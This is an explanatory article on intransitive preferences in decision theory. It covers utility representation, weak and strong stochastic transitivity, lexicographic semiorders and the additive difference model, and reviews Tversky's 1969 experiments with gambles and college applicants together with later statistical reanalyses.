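# Intransitive preferences: Tversky's 1969 evidence and the modelling of agents as utility maximisers

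## Preference, utility and repeated choice

A person has intransitive preferences if they prefer x to y and y to z but do not prefer x to z. Most theories of choice in economics and psychology rule this out. They describe a chooser by a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that one option is preferred to another exactly when its number is higher. No such function can represent intransitive preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people make intransitive choices regularly enough that an experimenter can predict where they will occur. Psychologists and statisticians still disagree about whether his data show this. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a preference when people answer the same question differently on different occasions.

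### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference relation is a set of comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y, in this person's view". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses these comparisons to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers x to y if they regard x as at least as good as y but not the other way round. They are indifferent between x and y if they regard each as at least as good as the other.

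Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the person regards at least one as at least as good as the other. This allows indifference but rules out being unable to compare the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Whether such a person violates completeness depends on what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, anyone who has to pick one of two options has a complete preference by default, but if it is a judgement about which option is better, the person may have no such judgement.

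Transitivity is the condition that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The simplest violation is a preference cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Suppose a utility function u described a person with this cycle. Then u(x) > u(y), u(y) > u(z) and u(z) > u(x), because u must assign a higher value to whichever option the person prefers. Together these inequalities imply that u(x) is larger than itself, which is impossible. Adding more options does not remove the contradiction, since the original three are still among them.

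The converse also holds for a finite set of options. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, some utility function describes them. Here transitivity has to hold for "at least as good as", which covers ties as well as strict preferences. One such function gives each option a utility equal to the number of options in the set, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so the count for x cannot be lower. If the person strictly prefers x to y, the count for x is higher, because it includes x and the count for y does not. In the cycle above, this method gives every option a utility of 2, and that tie matches none of the person's preferences.

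Utility in this sense is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, so the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. Expected utility theory, in the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, adds two conditions on preferences between gambles, continuity and independence. A person who meets all the conditions ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. The sizes of the differences between utilities then also matter. The theory still assumes completeness and transitivity, so a cycle rules out this kind of utility function too.

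Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. The standard illustration is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. Someone who likes coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No utility function can represent these preferences exactly, because it would have to give every pair of neighbouring cups the same number and still give the first cup a higher number than the last. This failure is much milder than a cycle, and one could attribute it to the drinker's limited sense of taste.

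### Asking the same question twice

In experiments, people sometimes choose differently when shown the same pair of options again, so their preferences are not fixed, as has been assumed so far. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed 155 people the same pairs of gambles four times each, without feedback. Across any two showings of a pair, people made the same choice 80.7 percent of the time. An earlier study by John Hey, which used a larger version of the same set of gambles, found 89.8 percent consistency from one round to the next. People were more consistent when the two gambles differed more in expected value. Changing the order of the pairs made no difference to consistency, which counts against the idea that the surrounding questions cause people to change their choices.

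Forgetting does not fully explain why people answer a repeated question differently. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* describes a 2017 experiment in which the experimenters asked some questions several times in a row and told participants they were doing so. Even then, 71 percent of participants gave different answers to the same question, almost always when neither option was clearly better.

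In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak considered three ways to explain inconsistent choices within a theory of preference. One could call every deviation a mistake by the subject, or say that the experimenter has misdescribed the options, and that a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes are different things. One could also read every reversal as indifference, so that a person who picks x over y, y over z and z over x is indifferent among all three. This last reading would rule out preference cycles by definition, and Davidson and Marschak thought it would make people indifferent about nearly everything.

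More recent data suggest that indifference explains some of the variation in people's repeated choices, but far from all of it. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each. About a quarter chose in line with an ordinal utility function across all 75 decisions, and around half of these people revealed at least one indifference. For the other roughly three quarters, no single ordering fits their choices, even with ties allowed.

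Davidson and Marschak, and later Tversky, instead defined preference through choice probabilities. P(x,y) is the probability that a chooser offered x and y takes x. Tversky counted x as preferred to y if P(x,y) is at least one half, and treated exactly one half as indifference. An experimenter can estimate P(x,y) by asking the same question many times, usually with other questions in between so that people do not just repeat a remembered answer.

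Nearly all the experiments on transitivity use forced choice, in which the participant must take one of the two options and may not answer "either" or "I can't say". This makes P(x,y) + P(y,x) = 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) point out in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* that forced choice also imposes completeness on the answers and excludes ties. Within one set of forced answers, any failure of transitivity is therefore a cycle, because someone who takes x over y and y over z must either take x over z, which is transitive, or z over x, which completes a cycle.

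The drawback of forced choice is that it can create cycles. Three options make three pairs and so eight possible patterns of answers, of which six are transitive and two are cycles. An indifferent person who flips a fair coin for each pair will produce a cycle one time in four. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, only 120 of them transitive, and the coin-flipper produces at least one cycle about 88 percent of the time. Partly for this reason, Dohmen and Gerasimou let their participants put off choosing, at a small expected cost. When people can decline, someone may choose x over y and y over z but give no answer on x and z, which violates transitivity without forming a cycle.

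### Transitivity for probabilities

When probabilities replace fixed preferences, transitivity must be restated, and there is more than one way to do so. Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) requires that if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least one half, so is P(x,z). In other words, the choices a person makes most of the time must be transitive. WST holds exactly when one can assign utilities such that u(x) is at least u(y) if and only if P(x,y) is at least one half. It is therefore the probabilistic counterpart of having an ordinal utility function, and it also ignores magnitudes, so a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99.

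Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) is a stricter condition. If P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x,z) must be at least as large as the larger of the two. We would expect this under a natural model of choice, the single-utility noise model, in which a person has one fixed utility function plus independent random noise. In its simplest form, P(x,y) depends only on the difference u(x) − u(y) and rises with it. When P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2, u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z). The utility gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and P(x,z) must be at least as large as either of the other probabilities.

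Observed choices often satisfy WST but violate SST. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) collects several cases, including one involving female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. In an experiment by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, the females chose call B over call A in 63 percent of trials, A over C in 84 percent, and B over C in 69 percent. All three figures are above one half, so WST holds, with B ranked first, A second and C last. SST fails because it would require the frogs to choose B over C at least 84 percent of the time.

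The usual explanation is that some pairs are easier to compare than others. He and Natenzon retell an example due to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, so the probability of choosing either is about one half. The child always chooses a second bicycle, identical but with a bell, over the first. SST then implies that the child would also always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony, which nobody expects. The bell makes the choice between the bicycles easy because they are otherwise equal, but it has little effect on the choice between a bicycle and the pony.

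Tversky and J. Edward Russo found the same thing with shapes, where one answer is correct. They asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. The inmates chose a slightly larger rectangle 85 percent of the time over one of similar shape, but 67 percent of the time over one of a different shape, although the two smaller rectangles had equal areas and were chosen equally often when shown together. So a failure of SST is evidence against a single utility function whose differences alone determine the choice probabilities, but it is not evidence of a cycle.

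The probabilities P(x,y) = 0.70, P(y,z) = 0.60 and P(x,z) = 0.40 violate both conditions. WST fails because the first two are above one half and the third is below it. Any violation of WST also violates SST, which here would require P(x,z) to be at least 0.70. Since the chooser takes z over x 60 percent of the time, the majority choices form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), and no ordinal utility function fits them.

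### Three things that "cycle" can mean

A cycle in a single round of choices, where someone answers each of three questions once, is the easiest kind to observe but the weakest evidence of intransitive preferences. Someone who answers by flipping a coin produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and people with firm preferences will also produce cycles if they sometimes slip. Suppose a person really ranks x over y over z and gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e, independently. A cycle results if they slip only on x against z, or if they slip on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The total probability of a cycle is e(1 − e), which is half the probability, 2e(1 − e), that the same person contradicts themselves when asked one question twice. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people contradicted themselves 19.3 percent of the time. If slips were the only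 cause and were equally likely on every pair, people with no intransitive preferences would therefore produce cycles in nearly 10 percent of triples.

A cycle in majority choices is harder to attribute to error. Over many rounds of the same questions, the person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each more often than not. If slips are independent and less likely than correct choices, a fixed transitive ranking cannot produce choice probabilities like these, because the person would choose the higher-ranked option in each pair with probability above one half. This is why Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity (WST). But the experimenter observes only counts, which can mislead when the true probabilities are close to one half. With an odd number of rounds, which prevents ties, the majority choices of someone who chooses by coin flip form a cycle one time in four, however many rounds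 there are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raise this problem in *Transitivity of Preferences* about some of the pairs in Tversky's study, where they think indifference was plausible.

The transitivity axiom forbids a cycle in a person's underlying preferences, in which the person ranks x above y, y above z and z above x at the same time. Nobody observes such a cycle directly, and the two observable kinds of cycle are imperfect guides to it. Someone whose preferences are cyclic a fifth of the time and follow one fixed ranking otherwise will show transitive majorities. Conversely, a majority cycle can come from a person whose ranking is transitive at every moment but changes from one round to the next. This is the idea behind the mixture model that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober set against Tversky's reading of his data.

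## How comparing options attribute by attribute produces cycles

Tversky was looking for cycles that result from a person's method of deciding, rather than random ones caused by slips or coin flips. Anyone who knows the method can predict which options will produce a cycle. Tversky described two such methods. In both, the person compares options one attribute at a time, such as price or size.

### Ignoring small differences

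Tversky's example is an employer who chooses between job applicants by their intelligence and experience. The employer cares far more about intelligence, but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable and that a small gap between two scores may mean nothing. So the employer sets a threshold, ε. If two applicants' intelligence scores differ by more than ε, the employer takes the more intelligent one. If the scores differ by ε or less, the employer treats the two as equally intelligent and takes the more experienced one. Suppose there are three applicants:

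| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The intelligence gap between x and y is exactly ε, which is too small to count, so the employer takes x, who has more experience. The gap between y and z is also ε, so the employer again takes the more experienced candidate, y. The gap between x and z is 2ε, which is large enough to count, so the employer takes z, who is more intelligent. The employer therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

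The cycle arises because the employer ignores each intelligence gap of ε but not the gap of 2ε that two of them add up to. This happens only if the threshold is at least ε and less than 2ε. With a threshold of 2ε or more, experience would decide all three choices and the employer would rank x first, y second and z last. With a threshold below ε, intelligence would decide all three and the ranking would be reversed. An experimenter who wants to observe cycles therefore has to space the options to suit the person's threshold, which varies from person to person. Tversky remarked that the difference between an IQ of 123 and one of 127 may seem significant to some people and negligible to others.

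Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which words are sorted by their first letter, and by their second only if the first letters are the same. "Semiorder" comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) gave axioms for people who cannot detect small differences in utility, like the coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, a person's strict preferences form a semiorder exactly when one can assign utilities so that the person prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + ε, for some fixed positive ε. Suzuki (2010) restates this theorem in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*.

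A semiorder by itself allows intransitive indifference but no cycle of strict preferences. If u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than ε, and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than ε, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2ε, so the person prefers x to z. The employer's preferences form a cycle because a second attribute decides the cases that would otherwise be ties.

Tversky acknowledged that essentially the same example had been discussed before. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, because $1,000 is worth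 more to him than rank. Davidson and colleagues raised the case as a difficulty for the transitivity axiom and answered that Mr. S.'s reasons could not justify his preferences, since whichever job he took, he would prefer another. Their answer concerns how people ought to choose, whereas Tversky wanted to know whether people actually choose as Mr. S. does.

Tversky thought that comparing options attribute by attribute sometimes produces cycles, and gave the example of someone buying a car. The buyer starts with the simplest model at $2,089 and adds power steering, for a total of $2,167, because the extra cost seems negligible. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 also seem worth adding, and after several more steps the car costs $2,593. The buyer may now prefer the simplest car after all, because the accessories together are not worth $504. Tversky admitted that the buyer could also have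 changed their mind about the accessories along the way, and a single purchase cannot show which explanation is right.

The rule extends to longer lists of attributes. In the version that Manzini and Mariotti (2009) start from in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, the person goes down the list until they reach an attribute on which the options differ by more than a fixed threshold, and decides by that attribute. Birnbaum (2010) notes that the priority heuristic, a more recent theory of how people choose between gambles, is a variant of the same rule.

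### Counting every difference

Someone who follows a lexicographic semiorder ignores much of the available information. The employer above ignores intelligence when comparing x with y, and experience when comparing x with z. No amount of experience can make up for an intelligence gap above the threshold. Tversky thought the rule too restrictive for many decisions and proposed a more general one, the additive difference model. It is essentially the same as a model H. William Morrison proposed in 1962.

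In this model the person gives each option a subjective value on each attribute, and uᵢ(x) is the value of x on attribute i. To compare x with y, the person takes the difference on each attribute, δᵢ = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y). A difference function, φᵢ, then converts each difference into a contribution to the decision, which is positive if x is better on that attribute and negative if y is better. The person adds up the contributions and prefers x to y if

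φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ) > 0.

Each difference function must be continuous and increasing, so a larger advantage counts for more. It must also satisfy φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), which means an advantage for x counts as much as an equal advantage for y. Without this condition, the decision could depend on which option is labelled x.

The more familiar alternative is the additive model, in which a person scores each option separately by adding up its values on all the attributes, then chooses the option with the higher score. If the two options are the rows of a table and the attributes are the columns, a person following the additive model adds up each row and compares the totals, while a person following the additive difference model compares the entries in each column and then adds up the results. Scoring options separately cannot produce a cycle, because the scores are a utility function.

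The two models lead to the same choices when every difference function is linear, so that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive weight tᵢ. Attribute i then contributes tᵢuᵢ(x) − tᵢuᵢ(y), and the sum equals a score for x minus a score for y. The person may still compare the options attribute by attribute, but nobody could tell this from their choices.

When a difference function is not linear, the choices can form a cycle. For the same three applicants, with ε = 1, suppose an intelligence difference contributes its square, negated if it is a disadvantage, and an experience difference contributes three quarters of its size.

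| Comparison | Intelligence: difference → contribution | Experience: difference → contribution | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | −1 → −1 | +2 → +1.5 | +0.5 | x |
| y against z | −1 → −1 | +2 → +1.5 | +0.5 | y |
| x against z | −2 → −4 | +4 → +3 | −1 | z |

The differences in intelligence and experience are both twice as large between x and z as between x and y. The contribution of experience doubles, but that of intelligence quadruples, which is enough to reverse the choice. The employer considers both attributes in every comparison. Tversky emphasised this because most earlier explanations of intransitive choice assumed that people shift their attention from one attribute to another and disregard some of the information. Regret theory, a later theory of choice between gambles, has a similar structure, with possible states of the world in place of attributes.

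This model becomes the lexicographic semiorder if the difference function for intelligence, φ₁, is zero up to the threshold and then jumps to a value larger than experience could ever contribute. The choice then depends on intelligence when the intelligence difference exceeds the threshold and on experience otherwise. This step function is flat in places and has a jump, so the model excludes it. But the model allows functions arbitrarily close to it, which is why Tversky called the semiorder a limiting case. With the 21st power of δ/1.5 in place of the square in the example, an intelligence difference of 1 contributes about 0.0002 and a difference of 2 contributes about 420.

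Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) discuss this restriction in *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement*. Because the difference functions must increase everywhere, the person notices every difference and has a transitive ranking on each attribute. A "weak" version of the model requires only that the functions never decrease, so it allows thresholds.

### Three attributes and majority rule

The mathematician Kenneth May had already found cycles with three attributes. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that one should expect cycles when preferences depend on many criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was the most intelligent, followed by y and then z. The order for beauty was y, z, x, and for wealth z, x, y. Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z, and z over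 x.

May proposed that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. All 17 cycles went in the direction this rule predicts. Choosing by coin flip would have produced about as many cycles, 15 or 16 on average, but about half would have gone the other way.

Deciding by the majority of criteria is another limiting case of the additive difference model, in which every advantage contributes +1 and every disadvantage −1, whatever its size. Less extreme difference functions can produce the same cycle. Suppose that on each criterion the partners score 3, 2 and 1 in order of rank. Then x is ahead of y by 1 on intelligence and by 1 on wealth, and behind by 2 on beauty. Comparing y with z and z with x also gives two advantages of 1 and one disadvantage of 2. If each difference contributes its own size, the sum is zero every time and the three partners tie. If each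 contributes its square root, the sum is about 2 − 1.41 = 0.59, which produces the students' cycle. If each contributes its square, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2, and the cycle reverses.

### Which difference functions rule out cycles

The marriage example uses the same difference function for all three attributes and still produces cycles unless the function is linear. Tversky proved that this is true in general. In his theorem, the condition for transitivity depends on how many attributes the options vary on:

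- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive if and only if the two difference functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t.
- With three or more, they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear.

The theorem concerns all the options one could construct by varying each attribute continuously over some range, so a person with a nonlinear difference function may well have transitive preferences within a particular small set of options.

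For the proof, suppose a person is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z. Transitivity then requires indifference between x and z. On each attribute, the difference between x and z is the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z. So if two sets of differences each produce indifference, adding them attribute by attribute must also produce indifference.

With one attribute there is nothing to prove, because the person always prefers whichever option is better on it.

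With two attributes, suppose that an advantage of a on the first exactly offsets a disadvantage of b on the second, so that φ₁(a) = φ₂(b). Adding this tie to itself n times shows that na must offset nb. Likewise, a/n must offset b/n, because if it offset some other amount c, then a would offset nc instead of b. Since the functions are continuous, the two attributes trade off at a fixed rate t = b/a, so any difference d on the first offsets td on the second. The employer with the squared difference function has no such rate, because an intelligence difference of 1 offsets an experience difference of 4/3, while an intelligence difference of 2 offsets one of 16/3.

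If the rate t is fixed, preferences are transitive however curved the functions u₁ and u₂ are. The person prefers x to y exactly when tδ₁ + δ₂ is positive, which is the same as scoring each option by tu₁ + u₂ and choosing the one with the higher score.

With three attributes, two options may be equal on one of them, so the result for two attributes applies to every pair of attributes. After a change of units, all three difference functions are therefore the same function φ. Suppose advantages of a and b on two attributes together offset a disadvantage of c on the third, so φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c). Because adding two ties must give another tie, c must be linear in a and b, say c = pa + qb. If b is zero, then φ(a) = φ(c), so c = a and p = 1. By the same argument, q = 1. This gives φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b), and the only continuous functions with this property are linear. With more than three attributes,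 the same argument applies to any three of them when the differences on the others are zero.

The proof shows that with a nonlinear function, indifference is sometimes intransitive, and strict cycles follow from this. Suppose a person is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but prefers x to z. After a very small improvement to y and a slightly larger one to z, the person prefers z to y and y to x. If the improvements are small enough, the person still prefers x to z, which completes the cycle.

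*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) gives a similar result for thresholds, which it credits to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. It considers people who add up the weighted differences between options but ignore any difference smaller than a threshold set for that attribute. With one attribute, only indifference can be intransitive. With two, strict cycles are possible unless multiplying each threshold by its attribute's weight gives the same number. With three or more, strict cycles are always possible.

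Tversky thought his theorem made intransitive preferences more plausible than they had seemed. Anyone who compares options by differences on three or more attributes will have a cycle among some options unless the functions that weigh those differences are linear. The theorem does not establish how common cycles are, and Tversky warned that they might be very hard to find without knowing the shape of these functions. If the functions are only slightly curved, cycles occur only among options that are nearly tied. Choice probabilities for such options are close to one half, which makes a majority cycle hardest to distinguish from chance.

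The theorem also constrains choice probabilities. Suppose that P(x,y) depends only on the sum of the contributions and rises with it. If weak stochastic transitivity (WST) holds for all possible options with three or more attributes, every difference function must be linear. The model then reduces to a single-utility noise model, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity (SST). WST and SST are therefore equivalent here, which Tversky found somewhat surprising. As a result, the model does not easily fit choosers like the túngara frogs, whose choices satisfied WST but not SST. If such choosers follow the model with three or more attributes, WST must also fail for some options that nobody tested.

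### How the display affects the comparison

Whether people score options separately or compare them attribute by attribute may depend on how the options are presented. Tversky expected people to score options separately when they see one complete option at a time, and to compare them when they see one attribute at a time. He gave the example of political campaigns. If each candidate appears alone and presents views on all the issues, voters are likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate. If the candidates all address one issue before moving on to the next, this encourages voters to compare them issue by issue.

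Tversky also thought that comparing options attribute by attribute is usually easier than judging each one as a whole. If one option is slightly better on every attribute, a person comparing attributes will see this at once, but may miss it when judging the options separately. People can also cancel out differences that are roughly equal. Someone choosing between two houses may feel that one's better style makes up for the other's better location, and then only has to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

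Another reason to compare options attribute by attribute is that values on the same attribute share a unit. It is easier to judge how much two applicants differ in intelligence than to judge the combined effect of one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability. By Tversky's count, scoring two options separately on n attributes takes 2n judgements that combine different attributes. Comparing them attribute by attribute takes only n of these, plus n easier comparisons within an attribute. For two applicants described on three attributes, separate scoring takes six hard judgements, while comparing by attribute takes three hard and three easy ones.

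These arguments rested on plausibility, and Tversky ran no experiment comparing the two kinds of display. But he used the idea to design his experiments with gambles and college applicants, choosing displays that made small differences on one attribute hard to judge.

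## Tversky's experiments with gambles and college applicants

By 1969 at least seven studies had tested weak stochastic transitivity (WST) on people's preferences, and none had found a significant violation. Tversky suspected that their designs explained this. Most had used many options and asked about each pair only a few times. Without a theory of how cycles arise, the experimenters had no way to pick options likely to produce one. Tversky instead used a few options, spaced so that anyone who ignores small differences would choose in a cycle, and asked about each pair many times. He wanted to know whether and under what conditions an experimenter can produce reliable cycles, and he said explicitly that he was not asking whether human preferences are transitive in general.

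### Five gambles

In the first experiment, students chose between gambles that paid a sum of money with some probability and otherwise paid nothing.

| | Gamble a | Gamble b | Gamble c | Gamble d | Gamble e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Probability of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Expected value | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

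Each gamble had its own card, which gave the payoff in figures but showed the probability only as the black sector of a disc. A spinner on such a disc decided whether the gamble paid. One step in probability was 15 degrees of the circle, which is easy to overlook or ignore, while the difference between $5.00 and $4.75 is obvious. The students also could not calculate expected values exactly.

Tversky expected some students to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, and so to take a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in probability between a and e is four times as large as between neighbours, and he expected the same students to take e over a. These choices form a cycle of five gambles, which must contain a cycle of three. If the student takes c over a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If the student takes a over c but d over a, then a, c and d form one. Otherwise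 the student takes a over d, and a, d and e form one.

Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates individually in a preliminary session. He showed them the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e three times each, mixed with pairs of unrelated gambles that made earlier answers harder to remember. He counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose at least twice. Eight of the 18 preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. He invited only these eight to the main experiment.

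The students came once a week for five weeks. In each session they saw all ten pairs of the five gambles four times, in random order among as many decoy pairs, and had to pick one gamble from each pair. Each student therefore made 20 choices for every pair. At the end of a session they played the gamble they had chosen on one of the trials, and the result was their only pay.

### How the students chose

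The table shows how often subject 1 chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | .75 | .70 | .45 | .15 |
| b | | .85 | .65 | .40 |
| c | | | .80 | .60 |
| d | | | | .85 |

Subject 1 usually took the higher payoff when the gambles were one or two steps apart, and the higher probability when they were three or four steps apart. Of the ten sets of three gambles, five form a cycle in this subject's majority choices:

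- a over b, b over d, d over a
- a over c, c over d, d over a
- a over c, c over e, e over a
- b over c, c over e, e over b
- b over d, d over e, e over b

Five is the largest number possible with five options, so these majority choices are as intransitive as they could be.

The evidence for some of the cycles is weak. Two of them depend on the choice of d over a, which subject 1 made 11 times out of 20, and two on the choice of e over b, made 12 times out of 20. The evidence is much stronger for the cycle of all five gambles that Tversky had predicted. Subject 1 chose a over b 15 times, c over d 16 times, and b over c, d over e and e over a 17 times each. If WST were true of this person, at least one of those five choices would have a probability of one half or less. Assuming the choices are independent, the subject would make such a choice 15 or more times out of 20 at most about 2 percent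 of the time, so chance is a poor explanation of this cycle.

Other students switched from payoff to probability at different distances. Averaging the proportions in Tversky's data by the number of steps between the gambles gives these percentages of choices for the higher payoff:

| Steps apart | Subject 1 | Subject 4 | Subject 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 68% | 86% |
| 2 | 65% | 40% | 77% |
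| 3 | 43% | 15% | 60% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 20% |

Subject 4 already favoured probability at two steps, subject 1 at three, and subject 6 only at four, as one would expect if people have different thresholds. But the percentages fall gradually, whereas a fixed threshold with occasional slips should produce one sudden drop. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, fitted two models to Tversky's data, one with a threshold and the other a simple additive difference model in which the preference for the higher payoff weakens steadily with distance. These models could explain the cycles of six of the eight subjects, and the additive difference model explained them better for five of the six. So the lexicographic semiorder was a good guide for designing the gambles, but most of the students probably did not follow it literally. Tversky said that other models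 could account for his results.

### The 1969 statistical tests

By Tversky's reading, six of the eight subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity, while subjects 7 and 8 seemed to satisfy it. Chance alone could produce that many violations, because with five options even someone who flips coins will usually produce a cycle. But random choice would produce cycles in both directions equally often, and Tversky reported that all the violations went in the direction he had predicted and almost all involved the gambles he had predicted.

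He also ran a likelihood ratio test on each subject. This test compares how probable the subject's choices are if WST holds with how probable they are if the choice probabilities can take any values:

Q = −2 ln(L_WST / L_free).

L_free is the likelihood of the data when each choice probability equals the observed proportion. For L_WST, Tversky replaced every proportion that was incompatible with WST by one half. For subject 1 these were the .45 for a over d, the .40 for b over e and the .15 for a over e. They add about 0.2, 0.8 and 10.8 to Q, so nearly all of the total of 11.8 comes from the pair a and e. Tversky compared Q with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each replaced proportion, which gave p < .01 for subject 1.

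The test rejected WST at the .05 level for five of the eight subjects. For subject 5, the result was significant only at the .10 level. As Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, failing to reject WST is not evidence that it holds, so the test does not show whether subjects 5, 7 and 8 had transitive majorities. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne identified an error in Tversky's use of the chi-square distribution. With a corrected method, Ranyard and colleagues found significant violations of WST for only subjects 1, 3 and 6.

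Tversky tested the lexicographic semiorder in the same way and rejected it only for subject 8. The version he tested predicts that subjects will usually choose the gamble with the higher payoff in the four neighbouring pairs and the one with the higher expected value between a and e. It makes no prediction for the other five pairs. This is still demanding, because only one in 32 random patterns of majority choices would match it. However, Tversky had selected the students for nearly this pattern, so the test mainly shows that most of them kept to it over the next five weeks.

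### Changing the spacing of the gambles

Tversky then compared three sets of gambles, using 36 Harvard undergraduates who had not taken part before. In a single session, each student saw the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair from every set three times. Set I was the original, Set II had larger differences in probability, and Set III had smaller differences in payoff. The last column shows how many students met the criterion from the preliminary session.

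| Set | Probabilities | Payoffs | Students meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 7/24 to 11/24, in steps of 1/24 | $5.00 to $4.00, in steps of 25¢ | 13 of 36 |
| II | 8/24 to 16/24, in steps of 2/24 | $5.00 to $4.00, in steps of 25¢ | 6 of 36 |
| III | 7/24 to 11/24, in steps of 1/24 | $3.70 to $3.30, in steps of 10¢ | 8 of 36 |

Both changes give people more reason to take the higher probability in neighbouring pairs. In Set II they gain more probability for the same 25 cents, and in Set III they give up only 10 cents for the same gain in probability. Fewer students therefore combined choosing by payoff between neighbouring gambles with choosing e over a. Tversky concluded that the amount of intransitivity an experimenter finds depends critically on how the options are spaced and displayed.

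These counts overstate the number of students with cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, call the criterion lenient, and a student can meet it with transitive preferences. Someone who ranks e first, then a, b, c and d, takes the higher payoff in three of the four neighbouring pairs and takes e over a. Someone who flips a coin for every choice has a 5 in 32 chance of meeting the criterion, so about five or six students out of 36 would meet it by chance. The results for Sets II and III are not far above this chance rate, but the 13 students for Set I and the eight out of 18 in the original preliminary session are well above it.

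### College applicants

In the second experiment, Tversky told 36 undergraduates that a college selection committee wanted to know which applicants students would admit. Each applicant's profile was a graph of percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions said that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. These instructions come close to describing the lexicographic semiorder, so one cannot infer from the results how often people would choose this way without prompting.

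In a preliminary session the students chose once between each pair of ten applicants, making 45 choices in all. The applicants' scores for intellectual ability rose from 63 to 90 in steps of three, while their scores for emotional stability fell from 96 to 42 and those for social facility from 95 to 5. Tversky kept the students who chose the applicant with less intellectual ability in at least six of the nine neighbouring pairs and the one with more in at least seven of the ten most widely separated pairs. Fifteen of the 36 students did so. If all 36 had flipped coins, one or two would have met both conditions.

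Tversky used the same 45 choices to estimate each student's threshold. For each possible threshold, he counted the times the student chose the applicant with lower intellectual ability when the gap in ability was no larger than the threshold, and the times the student chose the applicant with higher ability when the gap was no smaller. He used the threshold with the highest total as his estimate. For the student whose choices he printed in full, this was 9 points.

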